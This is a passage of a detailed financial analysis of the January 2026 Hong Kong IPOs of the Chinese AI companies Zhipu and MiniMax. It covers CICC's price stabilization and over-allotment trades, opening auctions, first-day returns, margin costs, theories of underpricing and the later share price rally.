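CICC's case is less straightforward because the SFC, in its 2002 conclusions, discussed resale as a way to reduce a "net long" position, in which the manager owns more shares than it owes. CICC was never net long, because it owed 5,612,900 shares and owned at most 722,600. The rule itself is broader and covers "any relevant securities acquired" through support purchases, provided that the manager sells them to close the position those purchases created. A separate provision lets the manager use the option to close the short position left by over-allocation. Together, the two provisions appear to permit what CICC did.

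CICC largely chose when to sell. The SFC did not want managers to hold shares for too long, but it let them decide when to sell, provided they limited the effect on the market. CICC could have sold at a profit by the end of the first day, when the shares closed about 13% above the offer price, but it sold none until they were at least 64% above it.

The rules do not specify who keeps the profit from price support, so the banks and the company settle this by contract. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, publishes a template for Hong Kong underwriting agreements. Under the template, the coordinating banks or the international underwriters, not the company, keep any profit and bear any loss. A footnote marks this clause as negotiable.

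Under ASIFMA's *Agreement Among International Underwriters (Hong Kong IPO Version)* (2024), the manager trades on behalf of all the international underwriters, who share the profits and losses according to a schedule agreed for each offering. If Zhipu's banks used similar terms, CICC may have had to share the gain with the other international underwriters.

Zhipu appears to have received no additional income from CICC's sales. It reported none, and the amount it expected from the over-allotment shares was their value at the offer price less about 3% in costs.

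### MiniMax: the option on the first day

MiniMax's shares more than doubled on January 9, so CICC had no reason to support the price. It exercised the over-allotment option in full that day. According to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions* (2026), CICC neither bought nor sold shares in the market to stabilize the price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
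| Shares over-allocated | 5,612,900 | 4,379,640 |
| Shares bought to support the price | 722,600 | None |
| Shares resold | 722,600 | None |
| Option exercised | In full on February 4 | In full on January 9 |
| Trading gain before costs | HK$53.8 million to HK$105.4 million | None |

Tiger Brokers puts the number of over-allocated MiniMax shares at 4,379,600, which is 40 fewer than in the table. The table's number is correct, because it is the maximum that MiniMax set for the option, and CICC used the option in full. The difference probably comes from rounding in translation. Chinese financial news often counts shares in units of 10,000, so 4,379,640 shares would be rounded to 437.96 units, which converts back to 4,379,600.

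The option protected the banks from a large loss. Buying the over-allotted shares at MiniMax's first-day closing price would have cost the banks nearly HK$790 million more than investors had paid for them. The purchases would also have exceeded the price ceiling for stabilizing purchases.

By exercising the option so early, CICC gave up the chance to buy the shares more cheaply if they fell below HK$165 in the following weeks. Such a fall was unlikely, since the price would have had to drop by more than half from its first-day close. Exercising early got MiniMax its money sooner and let CICC promptly return any borrowed shares or deliver those it still owed.

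Early exercise also left MiniMax's shares with less protection. CICC could have supported the price until February 5, but it no longer had a short position, so it or the other underwriters would have borne the risk of holding any shares it bought. At Zhipu, CICC kept its short position until the last day of the support period. It could have bought another 4,890,300 shares, worth HK$568 million at the offer price, before owning more than it owed. This meant a long wait for the buyers who had agreed to delayed delivery, because the new shares did not begin trading until February 9.

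### What the purchases show about Zhipu's first day

On January 8, CICC spent HK$84 million buying 722,600 Zhipu shares at the offer price, which shows that some investors were willing to sell for no profit despite the heavy public oversubscription. The purchases were equal to 9.7% of the number of shares allotted to the public and about 4% to 6% of the estimated free float.

The purchases probably took place early in the day, perhaps in the first hour, before the price moved clearly above HK$116.20. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported the date of the last purchase but not the time, so they could also have taken place during a later dip.

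CICC used only 13% of the buying capacity that its short position gave it, and selling at the offer price seems to have eased without much more support. CICC was not allowed to pay more than HK$116.20 to support the shares, so other investors' orders produced the 13% gain to the closing price. CICC's purchases may have helped indirectly by taking shares off the market and reassuring buyers.

These trades do not show what the price would have been without CICC. Other investors may have been ready to buy at HK$116.00, in which case the shares would have fallen by a few cents and then recovered. If there were few orders below the offer price, selling the same 722,600 shares could have pushed the price down sharply, and a visible loss might have led more holders to sell. Judging between these possibilities would require knowing how many shares investors were bidding for at each lower price when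 CICC bought.

Even then, a low for the day near HK$116.10 would be weak evidence that investors valued the shares at that level on their own. Investors knew from the prospectus that a bank might support the shares, and some may have bid at the offer price because they expected it to.

### Does price support help investors or mislead them?

The SFC, Hong Kong's securities regulator, argued for price support in *Securities and Futures (Price Stabilizing) Rules*, a December 2002 brief to the legislature on the rules of the same name. A new listing suddenly brings many shares to the market, which can briefly depress the price even if there are enough long-term buyers. A bank that buys shares during this period can smooth the fall and make it easier for companies to raise money.

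Zhipu's first day fits this argument reasonably well. About 51,000 public applicants received shares, most of them getting a single lot, and all could start selling at the same time. CICC bought some of the shares that holders wanted to sell, and the price then rose above the level at which CICC could buy.

The objection to price support is that a bank's purchases can make weak demand look stronger than it is. In the same brief, the SFC called price support "potentially manipulative" because it distorts the price that supply and demand would otherwise produce. Someone who paid HK$116.20 for Zhipu on January 8 might have mistaken CICC's orders for those of investors who wanted to own the company. The prospectus warned that a bank might support the price, but the public did not learn that CICC had done so until February 4.

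This kind of concealment does the most harm when the price falls after the support ends, because people who bought at the supported price lose money. That did not happen at Zhipu during the support period. Anyone who bought alongside CICC at the offer price could have sold for more than twice as much on February 2. Investors who sold to CICC missed that gain, although they probably got at least as much as they would have without its orders.

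Another concern is that the bank that decides whether a share needs support can also make money from the decision. It can profit from buying shares back when the price falls, and it earns fees on the additional shares when the price rises. As CICC's trades show, a brief dip followed by a large rise can be even more profitable. This doesn't mean that CICC bought more than it needed to, and its purchases were small compared with what it could have bought.

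Public disclosure gives investors only a limited check on this. After the support period, the manager must ensure public disclosure of the price range of any purchases, the date and price of the last one, and how much of the option it used. The rules do not require it to publish how many shares it bought or the prices at which it resold them. Outsiders can estimate the gain only because Zhipu's announcement included both.

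The exact figure should be in the register CICC had to keep of the time, price and size of every trade. The SFC can inspect the register at any time, and Zhipu could do so for three months after the support period, but the public has no right to see it. If the number of shares bought each day were published that evening, investors would know much sooner how much of the demand came from the bank. But sellers would also know how much buying capacity the bank had left, which could make the support less effective.

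## The first day of trading

Zhipu's shares closed at HK$131.50 on January 8, 13.2% above the offer price. MiniMax's closed at HK$345 on January 9, 109% above. Before costs, a board lot bought at the offer price gained HK$1,530 at Zhipu and HK$3,600 at MiniMax. Few applicants received shares, so the average one-lot application gained only about HK$77 at Zhipu and HK$101 at MiniMax.

### How the opening price is formed

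The 9 a.m. start in both companies' timetables is the start of an auction. Ordinary trading, in which the exchange matches orders continuously, begins at 9:30. HKEX's *Securities Market* divides the half-hour before that into four periods:

- **9:00 to 9:15:** brokers enter orders and can still change or cancel them.
- **9:15 to 9:20:** brokers can add orders but can't change or cancel any.
- **9:20 to 9:22:** the same rules apply, and the system matches the orders at a random moment.
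- **From matching to 9:30:** brokers can't enter, change or cancel orders.

An order either names a limit price or accepts whatever price the auction produces. The system then sets one price for everyone, the price at which the most shares can change hands, according to Mondo Visione's *HKEX To Launch Enhanced Pre-Opening Session For Its Securities Market* (2020). Suppose investors enter these orders for a new share:

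| Price | Lots buyers want at this price or higher | Lots sellers offer at this price or lower | Lots that can trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HK$130 | 100 | 950 | 100 |
| HK$120 | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| HK$116 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

The share opens at HK$120 because 400 lots can trade at that price. Buyers who bid HK$130 also pay HK$120. The 50 unsold lots offered at HK$120 stay in the queue when ordinary trading begins.

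### Whether a price limit applies

For a share that is already listed, limit orders in the auction must be within 15% of the previous day's close. A new listing has no previous close, so HKEX doesn't apply that limit when brokers first enter their orders. MiniMax opened at HK$235.40, above the HK$189.75 maximum that a 15% limit based on its offer price would have allowed.

A narrower rule applies from 9:15. The opening price must fall between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell in the system at that time, so late orders cannot push the price beyond what earlier orders had reached.

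Once trading is under way, the main restriction is that HKEX rejects orders priced at nine times the current price or more, or at a ninth of it or less. With MiniMax at HK$235.40, that ruled out orders at HK$2,118.60 and above or at about HK$26 and below. Limits this wide can catch typing errors but do little to slow a rally.

HKEX's *Trading Mechanism for VCM* (2024) also describes a mechanism for limiting sudden price moves. If a large company's share is about to trade more than 10% away from its price five minutes earlier, the exchange confines trading to a price band for five minutes. The threshold is 15% for medium-sized companies and 20% for small ones. Among ordinary shares, the mechanism covers only members of the Hang Seng Composite size indexes, so it didn't apply to Zhipu or MiniMax on their first day.

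### Zhipu on January 8

Zhipu opened at HK$120, up 3.3%, and briefly fell below the offer price, according to Zhou in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reported a low of HK$116.10 during the session. Caixin's *Three Tech IPOs Debut in Hong Kong With Mixed Performances* (2026) says the shares dipped initially, then reached HK$126 that morning. CICC probably made its support purchases during this dip.

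The price kept rising for most of the day, to HK$130 at the midday break and HK$131 in mid-afternoon. RTHK's *Tech retreat fails to dent gains by mainland trio* (2026) gives the close as HK$131.50, up 13.17%.

The rest of the market fell. The Hang Seng Index, the main measure of large Hong Kong shares, lost 309.64 points, or 1.17%, to close at 26,149.31, and the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 1.05%.

Two lower figures for Zhipu's gain have different origins:

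- **About 12%** was the gain at the midday break. Zhitong Finance's *Changes in Hong Kong stocks* (2026) reported it at 12:33 p.m., with the price at HK$130.
- **12.4%, with a close of HK$130.60,** comes from Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, an article by the financial news outlet Yicai.

This report uses HK$131.50 as Zhipu's first-day closing price, the figure given by RTHK, The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* and Zhitong Finance's *Hong Kong stocks closed (01.08)* (2026). Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, puts the closing market value at about HK$57.89 billion, which is consistent with 440,230,190 shares at that price.

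Lv's HK$130.60 may be a price from shortly before the official close. After ordinary trading ends, Hong Kong holds an auction that sets the closing price of the shares it covers. The auction can move the price by up to 5% from a reference price. HK$130.60 and HK$131.50 differ by only 0.7%, so a reporter who noted the price just before the auction could easily have published the lower figure.

### MiniMax on January 9

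MiniMax shares opened 42.7% above their offer price, at HK$235.40. They were trading at HK$294 at the midday break, 78% above the offer price (The Bamboo Works, *MiniMax shares soar in Hong Kong debut*), and closed at HK$345 (RTHK, *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut*, 2026).

China Daily's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026), last updated at 3:28 p.m., reports that the shares had risen by as much as 91%, to about HK$315. They rose further before the close, finishing about HK$30 above that price.

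*MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* (Zhang, 2026), also published by Yicai, gives a lower close of HK$335, up 103%. It puts the day's highest gain at 108%, below the 109% gain at the official close. A day's high can't be lower than its close, so the article's prices must date from before trading ended. The article also gives Zhipu's first-day gain as 14.4%, which matches neither the official gain nor Yicai's figure from the day before.

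A third version, in *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut* (Wang, 2026), has the correct closing price but a gain of 109.9%. The increase from HK$165 to HK$345 is 109.09%, so the writer probably dropped the zero after the decimal point.

The same article puts MiniMax's market value at HK$106.7 billion, which is 309,255,668 shares at HK$345 each. With the over-allotment shares included, the value is HK$108.2 billion.

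| | Zhipu, January 8 | MiniMax, January 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165.00 |
| Opening price | HK$120.00 (+3.3%) | HK$235.40 (+42.7%) |
| Price at midday | HK$130.00 (+11.9%) | HK$294.00 (+78.2%) |
| Closing price | HK$131.50 (+13.2%) | HK$345.00 (+109.1%) |
| Change from open to close | +9.6% | +46.6% |
| Market value at the close | HK$57.9 billion | HK$106.7 billion |

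Investors who got no shares in the ballot could still have made money by buying at the open. MiniMax rose HK$70.40 in the opening auction and another HK$109.60 afterwards, for a total gain of HK$180. Zhipu rose HK$3.80 in the auction and another HK$11.50 afterwards, for a total gain of HK$15.30.

Zhipu rose a further 20.6% on the day of MiniMax's debut, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). That implies a price of about HK$158.60 and a market value of HK$69.8 billion. Zhipu ended its second trading day about 36% above its offer price, and MiniMax was worth about one and a half times as much.

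### Turnover and the free float

Zhipu's turnover, the total value of shares traded, was probably HK$1.503 billion when Zhitong Finance reported it at 10:57 a.m. on January 8, less than an hour and a half after ordinary trading began. An English translation of the report gives "HK$1,503 billion", which can't be right because turnover in the whole Hong Kong market was HK$268.3 billion for the full day. Chinese news reports usually count large sums in units of 100 million, so the original figure was probably 15.03 of those units.

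On that reading, a large part of Zhipu's free float had already changed hands:

1. Trades up to then took place between HK$116.10 and roughly HK$127.
2. HK$1.503 billion ÷ HK$127 = 11.8 million shares, and HK$1.503 billion ÷ HK$116.10 = 12.9 million shares.
3. The free float was between 11.7 million and 17.4 million shares.
4. Turnover was therefore between 68% and 110% of the free float.

Morning turnover was heavy relative to the small supply of shares, but this doesn't mean that most of the original holders had sold. A day trader can buy and sell the same share several times in a morning, and each sale adds to turnover. CICC's HK$84 million of purchases equalled less than 6% of morning turnover, and the full-day total was higher still.

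RTHK, Yicai and China Daily reported MiniMax's debut but did not give the day's turnover. If no shares issued before the IPO could trade, MiniMax's free float was between 12.7 million and 17.1 million shares. Turnover equal to the free float would have been worth between HK$3.0 billion (12.7 million shares at the opening price) and HK$5.9 billion (17.1 million shares at the closing price).

### What a successful application earned

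An investor who won one lot and sold it at the first day's close made:

- Zhipu: (HK$131.50 − HK$116.20) × 100 shares = HK$1,530
- MiniMax: (HK$345 − HK$165) × 20 shares = HK$3,600

Multiplying a successful applicant's gain by the chance of success gives the expected gain, the average over all one-lot applicants, including those who received nothing. Only successful applicants bear the purchase fees of 1% brokerage and about 0.0085% in levies and trading fees, because the others get their money back.

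| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain on one lot | HK$1,530 | HK$3,600 |
| Chance of receiving the lot | 5% | 2.81% |
| Expected gain per application | HK$76.50 | HK$101.16 |
| Purchase fees on one lot | HK$117.19 | HK$33.28 |
| Expected gain after purchase fees | HK$70.64 | HK$100.22 |
| Expected gain as a share of the payment | 0.6% | 3.0% |

MiniMax's shares rose about eight times as much as Zhipu's in percentage terms, but the expected gain from applying for one lot was only about 30% to 40% higher, because MiniMax's lots were smaller and applicants were less likely to receive one.

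A Zhipu applicant had to sell at about HK$117.37 a share to recover the purchase fees, so selling at the offer price lost HK$117 on the lot. Selling at the opening price made about HK$263 on a Zhipu lot and HK$1,375 on a MiniMax lot after purchase fees. Waiting until January 9 raised the gain on a Zhipu lot to about HK$4,240 before fees, more than a MiniMax lot made on its first day.

These figures leave out the costs of selling, which include the broker's commission and stamp duty of 0.1%. A HK$100 commission would have taken 7% of the gain on a Zhipu lot and 3% of the gain on a MiniMax lot. A flat charge for each application would have mattered much more, because unsuccessful applicants would have paid it too. A HK$100 application charge would have turned the expected gain on a Zhipu application into an expected loss of about HK$29 and reduced MiniMax's expected gain to almost nothing.

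### Interest on margin loans

Interest was potentially the largest cost for investors who borrowed to place big orders. They paid it on the whole loan but received only a tiny fraction of the shares they had ordered.

The effect depends on the size of the order. Take an investor who applied for 10,000 Zhipu shares and borrowed 90% of the HK$1,173,719 payment for three days:

1. The investor had a 62% chance of 100 shares, or 62 shares on average.
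2. Each share gained HK$15.30, less HK$1.17 in purchase fees, so the expected gain was about HK$876.
3. The loan was HK$1,056,347, and HK$876 is 0.083% of that.
4. Over three days, 0.083% is equivalent to about 10.1% a year.

If the broker charged more than 10.1% a year, the investor could expect to lose money. The table repeats the calculation for other orders.

| Order | Average shares received | Expected gain after purchase fees | Loan | Break-even interest rate |
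| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu, 10,000 shares | 62 | HK$876 | HK$1.06 million | 10.1% |
| Zhipu, 20,000 shares | 100 | HK$1,413 | HK$2.11 million | 8.1% |
| Zhipu, 50,000 shares | 150 | HK$2,119 | HK$5.28 million | 4.9% |
| Zhipu, 935,500 shares (the maximum) | 1,300 | HK$18,366 | HK$98.8 million | 2.3% |
| MiniMax, 4,000 shares | 20 | HK$3,567 | HK$0.60 million | 72% |

An investor who borrowed at 5% a year to place the maximum Zhipu order would have paid about HK$40,600 in interest. Selling at the first day's close, when the shares were up 13%, would have brought in a gain of HK$18,366, leaving a net loss of about HK$22,000. A MiniMax investor who ordered 4,000 shares would have paid about HK$250 in interest at the same rate and made more than HK$3,300 after interest.

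Brokers may have charged less than 5%, because the cap on their deposits meant that a large loan required little of their own money. Some investors may therefore have borrowed cheaply enough to profit even from the largest orders. They still had to apply before knowing how many shares they would receive or how the share price would move.

### Other debuts that week

Two other technology companies began trading on the same day as Zhipu. Edge Medical, which makes surgical robots, closed up 30.9% at HK$56.60, and the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX closed up 8.4% at HK$156.80. Another chip designer, Biren, had listed on January 2. It closed that day at HK$34.46, up 76% from its offer price of HK$19.60, according to *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026).

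| Company | First day | Money raised | First-day gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biren | January 2 | US$717 million | 76% |
| Edge Medical | January 8 | HK$1.2 billion | 30.9% |
| Zhipu | January 8 | HK$4.35 billion | 13.2% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | January 8 | HK$3.68 billion | 8.4% |
| MiniMax | January 9 | HK$4.8 billion | 109.1% |

Cha and Li report a weighted average first-day gain of nearly 23% for Hong Kong listings that raised at least US$700 million between 2020 and 2025. Zhipu's gain was well below that average, while MiniMax's was almost five times the average. The comparison is approximate because each company raised somewhat less than US$700 million at listing.

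The two chip designers gave up much of their early gains. Iluvatar opened at HK$190.20, 31.5% above its offer price, according to Zhitong Finance, and closed 17.6% below that opening price. Biren peaked at nearly 119% above its offer price and closed about a fifth below that peak. Zhipu and MiniMax both closed well above their opening prices.

On the morning of January 8, Caixin contrasted Zhipu's modest gain with a surge in the other two shares, but by the close Zhipu's gain had overtaken Iluvatar's. An article in The Exchange Asia nevertheless says Zhipu trailed hardware companies that had strong debuts, and lists Iluvatar among them.

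Every company that debuted in Hong Kong that week and raised more than US$100 million closed above its offer price on January 9. Bochanis and Kennedy (2026), in *International IPO Weekly Winners & Losers*, report gains of 42% for the biotech company Ribo and 26% for the copper producer Jinxun, so the gains were not confined to AI. Their figures of 37% for Zhipu and 20% for Iluvatar cover two days of trading, while MiniMax's 109% covers one.

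## Why the shares rose and why MiniMax rose more

At the close of their first trading days, the shares Zhipu had sold were worth HK$0.57 billion more than investors had paid, and MiniMax's were worth HK$5.26 billion more. Both companies had gone public at a valuation of about HK$51 billion, but investors valued MiniMax much more highly once trading began. Press reports attributed its larger gain to its consumer apps and overseas sales. The preference for MiniMax had reversed by October 22, when Zhipu closed at about four times its offer price and MiniMax closed slightly below its own.

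### Money left on the table

The usual calculation multiplies the number of shares sold by the difference between the first-day close and the offer price:

- Zhipu: 37,419,500 × (HK$131.50 − HK$116.20) = HK$572.5 million
- MiniMax: 29,197,600 × (HK$345 − HK$165) = HK$5,255.6 million

Economists call the gap between what a company receives for its shares and their value at the first-day close "money left on the table". MiniMax received HK$165 for each share, and the shares closed at HK$345. The amount it left on the table exceeds the HK$4.82 billion it raised at listing and would have funded 2.7 years of research and development at its 2025 rate. Zhipu's amount is 13% of what it raised. Including the over-allotment shares, which the banks also sold at the offer price, the totals are HK$0.66 billion for Zhipu and HK$6.04 billion for MiniMax.

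Existing shareholders bear the cost of a low offer price. At HK$345 a share, MiniMax could have raised the same HK$4.82 billion by selling 14.0 million shares instead of 29.2 million. Its earlier shareholders would then have kept about 95% of the company instead of 91%.

The table divides the first-day gain among the buyers, in millions of Hong Kong dollars. It leaves out the over-allotment shares.

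| Buyers | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cornerstone investors | 392.9 | 2,970.7 |
| Other institutions | 65.1 | 1,370.8 |
| Public | 114.5 | 914.0 |
| Total | 572.5 | 5,255.6 |

Cornerstone investors had more than half of the gain in each offering, but only on paper, because they could not sell until July. At MiniMax, existing shareholders and their associates supplied 47% of the cornerstone money, so about HK$1.4 billion of the gain went to them.

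These sums overstate what the companies could have raised. MiniMax's small free float traded at HK$345, but to sell 29.2 million shares at that price, the company would have needed enough buyers willing to pay it, including investors who would take 16.5 million of the shares and promise not to sell for six months. Some first-day buyers may also have wanted the shares because the offering had been so popular, and a much higher offer price would have made it less popular by discouraging some applicants.

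A smaller increase, to HK$200 a share, seems more plausible. It would have raised another HK$1.02 billion, about a fifth of the amount MiniMax left on the table. Institutions had ordered, at HK$165, almost 37 times the shares initially set aside for them, so there was probably room for some increase, but it's unclear how many of those orders would have remained at HK$200.

At least one analyst thought Zhipu's offer price was low as well. The Exchange Asia reports that Douglas Kim of the research platform Smartkarma valued the shares at HK$223, 92% above that price.

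### Three theories of underpricing

In most stock markets, new shares rise on average on their first day of trading. Economists have proposed many explanations for why companies would accept this, and three of these explanations make predictions that can be compared with the Zhipu and MiniMax offerings.

#### The winner's curse

Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) divides investors into those who know what a company is worth and those who don't. Informed investors apply only for shares priced below their worth. Uninformed investors apply for every offering, so they compete with informed investors for underpriced shares and are the only buyers of overpriced ones.

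Suppose half of all new shares rise 20% on the first day and half fall 10%. The average gain is 5%. An uninformed investor orders HK$1,000 of one good offering and HK$1,000 of one bad one:

1. In the good offering, heavy demand means the investor gets only HK$100 of shares and gains HK$20.
2. In the bad offering, the investor gets the full HK$1,000 of shares and loses HK$100.
3. The investor has lost HK$80, although the average offering went up.

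Uninformed investors who expect this will stop applying. Companies that need their money have to lower the offer price until these investors break even after rationing. Rock's theory therefore predicts that large gains will come with small allotments, and that applicants' average profit will be close to what they could have earned on a safe investment.

Zhipu's offering fits the theory well. Public investors ordered HK$252.1 billion of shares and gained HK$114.5 million on the shares they received, or 0.045% of the value of their orders. If every order had tied up its full value for three days, the return would have been about 5.5% a year before fees. MiniMax's applicants had lower odds of receiving shares and a larger gain, as the theory predicts, but their return was higher than it can explain. They gained 0.24% of the value of their orders, or about 29% a year on the same assumptions.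 Most applicants put up only part of the money, so these rates are more useful for comparing the two offerings than for estimating anyone's actual return.

Other evidence fits the winner's curse less well. The curse depends on bad offerings that leave uninformed investors with losses, but all the larger Hong Kong debuts in the week of the two listings rose. Hong Kong's clawback also weakens the curse by giving the public more shares when an offering is popular. Rock's model describes a company that sets its price before it knows the demand, as Zhipu did. MiniMax's banks saw the orders before they chose a price, so by Rock's logic MiniMax should have needed the smaller discount.

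#### Paying investors for information

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt (1989), in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues*, explain underpricing as a payment for information. A fund that thinks highly of a company has a reason to hide it, because showing enthusiasm raises the price it will pay. The bank can overcome this by giving more shares to funds that bid strongly and raising the price only part of the way to what those bids justify. The funds profit from bidding honestly, and the company still gets a better price than if they had all hidden their interest.

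The theory predicts larger first-day gains for companies that price near the top of their range, because that price reflects only part of the good news. Kathleen Hanley found this pattern among American IPOs in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993).

MiniMax also fits the theory. It priced at the top of its range, enlarged the offering and then more than doubled on the first day. Zhipu's price was fixed, so institutions had no reason to hide strong demand and the banks could not raise the price to match it. The theory therefore does little to explain Zhipu's 13% gain.

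The theory may explain why there was a discount, but probably not why it was so large. Strong orders could move MiniMax's price from HK$158, the middle of the range, to HK$165, an increase of 4.4%. A gain of HK$180 a share is a very large reward for information that raised the price by HK$7. The institutions that placed orders during the offering, which the theory says the discount should reward, also had only 26% of the first-day gain on the shares sold at listing. The public, which had no say in the price, had 17%, and the cornerstone investors, whose allotments were guaranteed before the order book opened, had 57%.

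#### Optimistic investors

In theories based on sentiment, the first-day price is too high, and the offer price may be reasonable or even generous to the company. Edward Miller argues in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that when investors disagree about a share and pessimists can't easily bet against it, the most optimistic investors set the price. The fewer shares there are, the fewer optimists it takes to buy them all, and the higher the price.

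*Hot Markets, Investor Sentiment, and IPO Pricing*, by Alexander Ljungqvist, Vikram Nanda and Rajdeep Singh (2006), offers an explanation for why a company would not simply charge optimistic investors more. In its model, these investors arrive gradually, and the company sells to institutions that hold the shares and resell them over time. The institutions demand a discount because the optimism may end before they have finished selling. Both this model and Miller's account predict a high early price followed by poor returns. Miller's also implies that the price will fall as lock-ups end and more shares reach the market.

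Enthusiasm for AI was high. In Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*, HSBC analysts describe strong demand for AI, and executives and industry watchers say the two listings helped Beijing's AI ambitions. Investors were more enthusiastic about MiniMax than Zhipu, placing public orders worth 1.5 times as much and institutional orders worth 2.3 times as much. Because the difference was larger among institutions, inexperienced small investors can't fully explain it.

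Sentiment theories are hard to test because the clearest sign of optimism is the price that optimism is supposed to explain. Later prices are a better test, although they also reflect news that nobody had in January.

### Explanations for the gap

A popular business can't by itself explain a first-day gain, though it can explain a high share price. MiniMax had described its customers and sales in its prospectus. If its offer price of HK$165 had reflected everything investors liked about the company, the shares would have opened close to that price. A full explanation has to cover both why investors preferred MiniMax to Zhipu and why the offer prices did not reflect that preference.

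#### Consumer apps and overseas sales

*MiniMax, China's second AI tiger to go public, soars in Hong Kong*, a Reuters story on Zawya, was published during MiniMax's first day of trading. It quotes a commentator named Su, who thought MiniMax's consumer business appealed more to investors looking for fast growth than Zhipu's work for companies and governments did. Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) reports that investors favoured MiniMax after the listing because its overseas revenue exceeded Zhipu's.

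The overseas figures support this. MiniMax had about US$39 million in revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025, or US$4.3 million a month. Zhipu averaged US$4.4 million a month from all its customers in the first half of the year.

The growth figures available in January don't clearly favour MiniMax. Its average monthly revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 2.3 times that of 2024, while Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than four times that of the same half of 2024. The periods differ, and Zhipu's comparison starts from an unusually weak half-year, but an investor who cared only about recent growth had good reason to buy Zhipu. Investors may have thought that MiniMax's app and overseas markets could become much larger, or that its growth would depend less on winning individual contracts.

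#### The limit on both prices

The difference between a fixed price and a price range matters less here than Benveniste and Spindt's theory suggests. The theory gives a reason to expect a larger jump after a price range, but both companies had set a maximum price before the new year, and Biren's strong debut came only on January 2.

This limit is probably the main reason MiniMax's offer price did not reflect the demand for its shares, but it was just as strict for Zhipu, so it doesn't explain why demand for the two companies' shares differed.

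Because MiniMax had a price range, pricing at the top showed that institutions wanted more shares, as did enlarging the offering. Zhipu's fixed price of HK$116.20 didn't show whether its order book was strong or merely adequate. But both companies published their subscription multiples the night before trading, so buyers of Zhipu also knew that demand had been heavy.

#### Access for American institutions

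Only MiniMax let large American institutions buy shares in its IPO. This could have strengthened its order book, although there is little evidence of how much they bought.

Zhipu's exclusion of Americans from its IPO could instead have increased its first-day gain. If Americans could still buy the shares on the exchange, their orders would have arrived when trading began. The exclusion helps to explain why MiniMax rose more only if American investors also avoided Zhipu's shares on the exchange, whether for legal reasons or out of caution.

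Zhipu let large American institutions buy in when it sold more shares in July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). By then, the share price was already more than 15 times the IPO price, so a high valuation evidently did not require American participation in the IPO.

#### Competition from other listings

Zhipu began trading on the same day as two other technology companies, Iluvatar and Edge Medical, in a falling market. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told The Exchange Asia that investors still preferred "tangible infrastructure". He thought hardware companies had clearer government support and that the size of their markets was easier to estimate. According to the same article, AI software companies faced fierce competition, pressure on prices and limited access to advanced chips.

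A general preference for hardware was a reasonable explanation on January 8, but it can't explain why MiniMax rose eight times as much as Zhipu a day later. Both companies develop AI software, face the same competitors and need the same chips, yet MiniMax rose more than any of the hardware companies that had listed earlier that month. Iluvatar, a hardware company, gained less than Zhipu. The three debuts on January 8 may still have divided investors' attention and cash.

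#### The small number of tradable shares

*两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, argues that both shares rose partly because the companies had sold only small stakes.

The scarcity of tradable shares probably made both prices more volatile. On the first day it should have raised Zhipu's price more, because Zhipu's free float was worth less at the offer price. Zhipu still gained less, so the gap in demand between it and MiniMax must have been even larger than one would infer from the prices.

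#### One day or three

Part of the gap comes from measuring each company only on its first day. Zhipu rose another 20.6% on January 9. On Monday, January 12, Zhipu rose 31.4% and MiniMax rose 15.4%, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026). That put Zhipu at about HK$208, 79% above its offer price, and MiniMax at about HK$398, 141% above its own.

At their first-day closes, MiniMax was worth 1.84 times as much as Zhipu, but by January 12 the ratio had fallen to about 1.35. Investors may have been unwilling to pay high prices for either company until one had listed successfully, and Zhipu listed first. On January 9, MiniMax's buyers already knew that Zhipu had recovered from its early dip to close up 13%, and they could see its shares rising as they traded.

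Two offerings are too few to separate these causes. The companies differed in their customers, overseas sales, eligible buyers, pricing method, listing date, lot size and free float, and any combination of these could have produced the two gains. The evidence does show that some explanations, such as scarcity or a preference for hardware, are not sufficient on their own. Estimating how much each of the others contributed would require many offerings that differed in one respect but were otherwise similar.

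### Prices and share sales after January 9

By February 16, both shares had gained at least 300% since listing, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026), which attributed the gains to improvements in the companies' models. MiniMax had just released M2.5. Ke Yan, head of research at DZT Research in Singapore, said it performed very close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. MiniMax shares peaked at HK$1,330 on March 18, about eight times the offer price.

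Zhipu then pulled far ahead of MiniMax. On May 29 its shares touched HK$1,993, fell to HK$1,500 within half an hour and closed at HK$1,595. 虎嗅网 puts Zhipu's market value that evening at 2.7 times MiniMax's. 财新 reported that the shares had dropped to HK$1,097 by June 12. They then rose to a record HK$2,980 on June 22, when Zhipu was worth about HK$1.33 trillion at that price, 26 times its value at the IPO.

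The table compares closing prices with the offer prices. The January figures are calculated from the daily percentage changes, and MiniMax's May price from its market value.

| Date | Zhipu (HK$) | Change from offer price | MiniMax (HK$) | Change from offer price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 12 | About 208 | +79% | About 398 | +141% |
| May 29 | 1,595 | +1,273% | About 840 | +409% |
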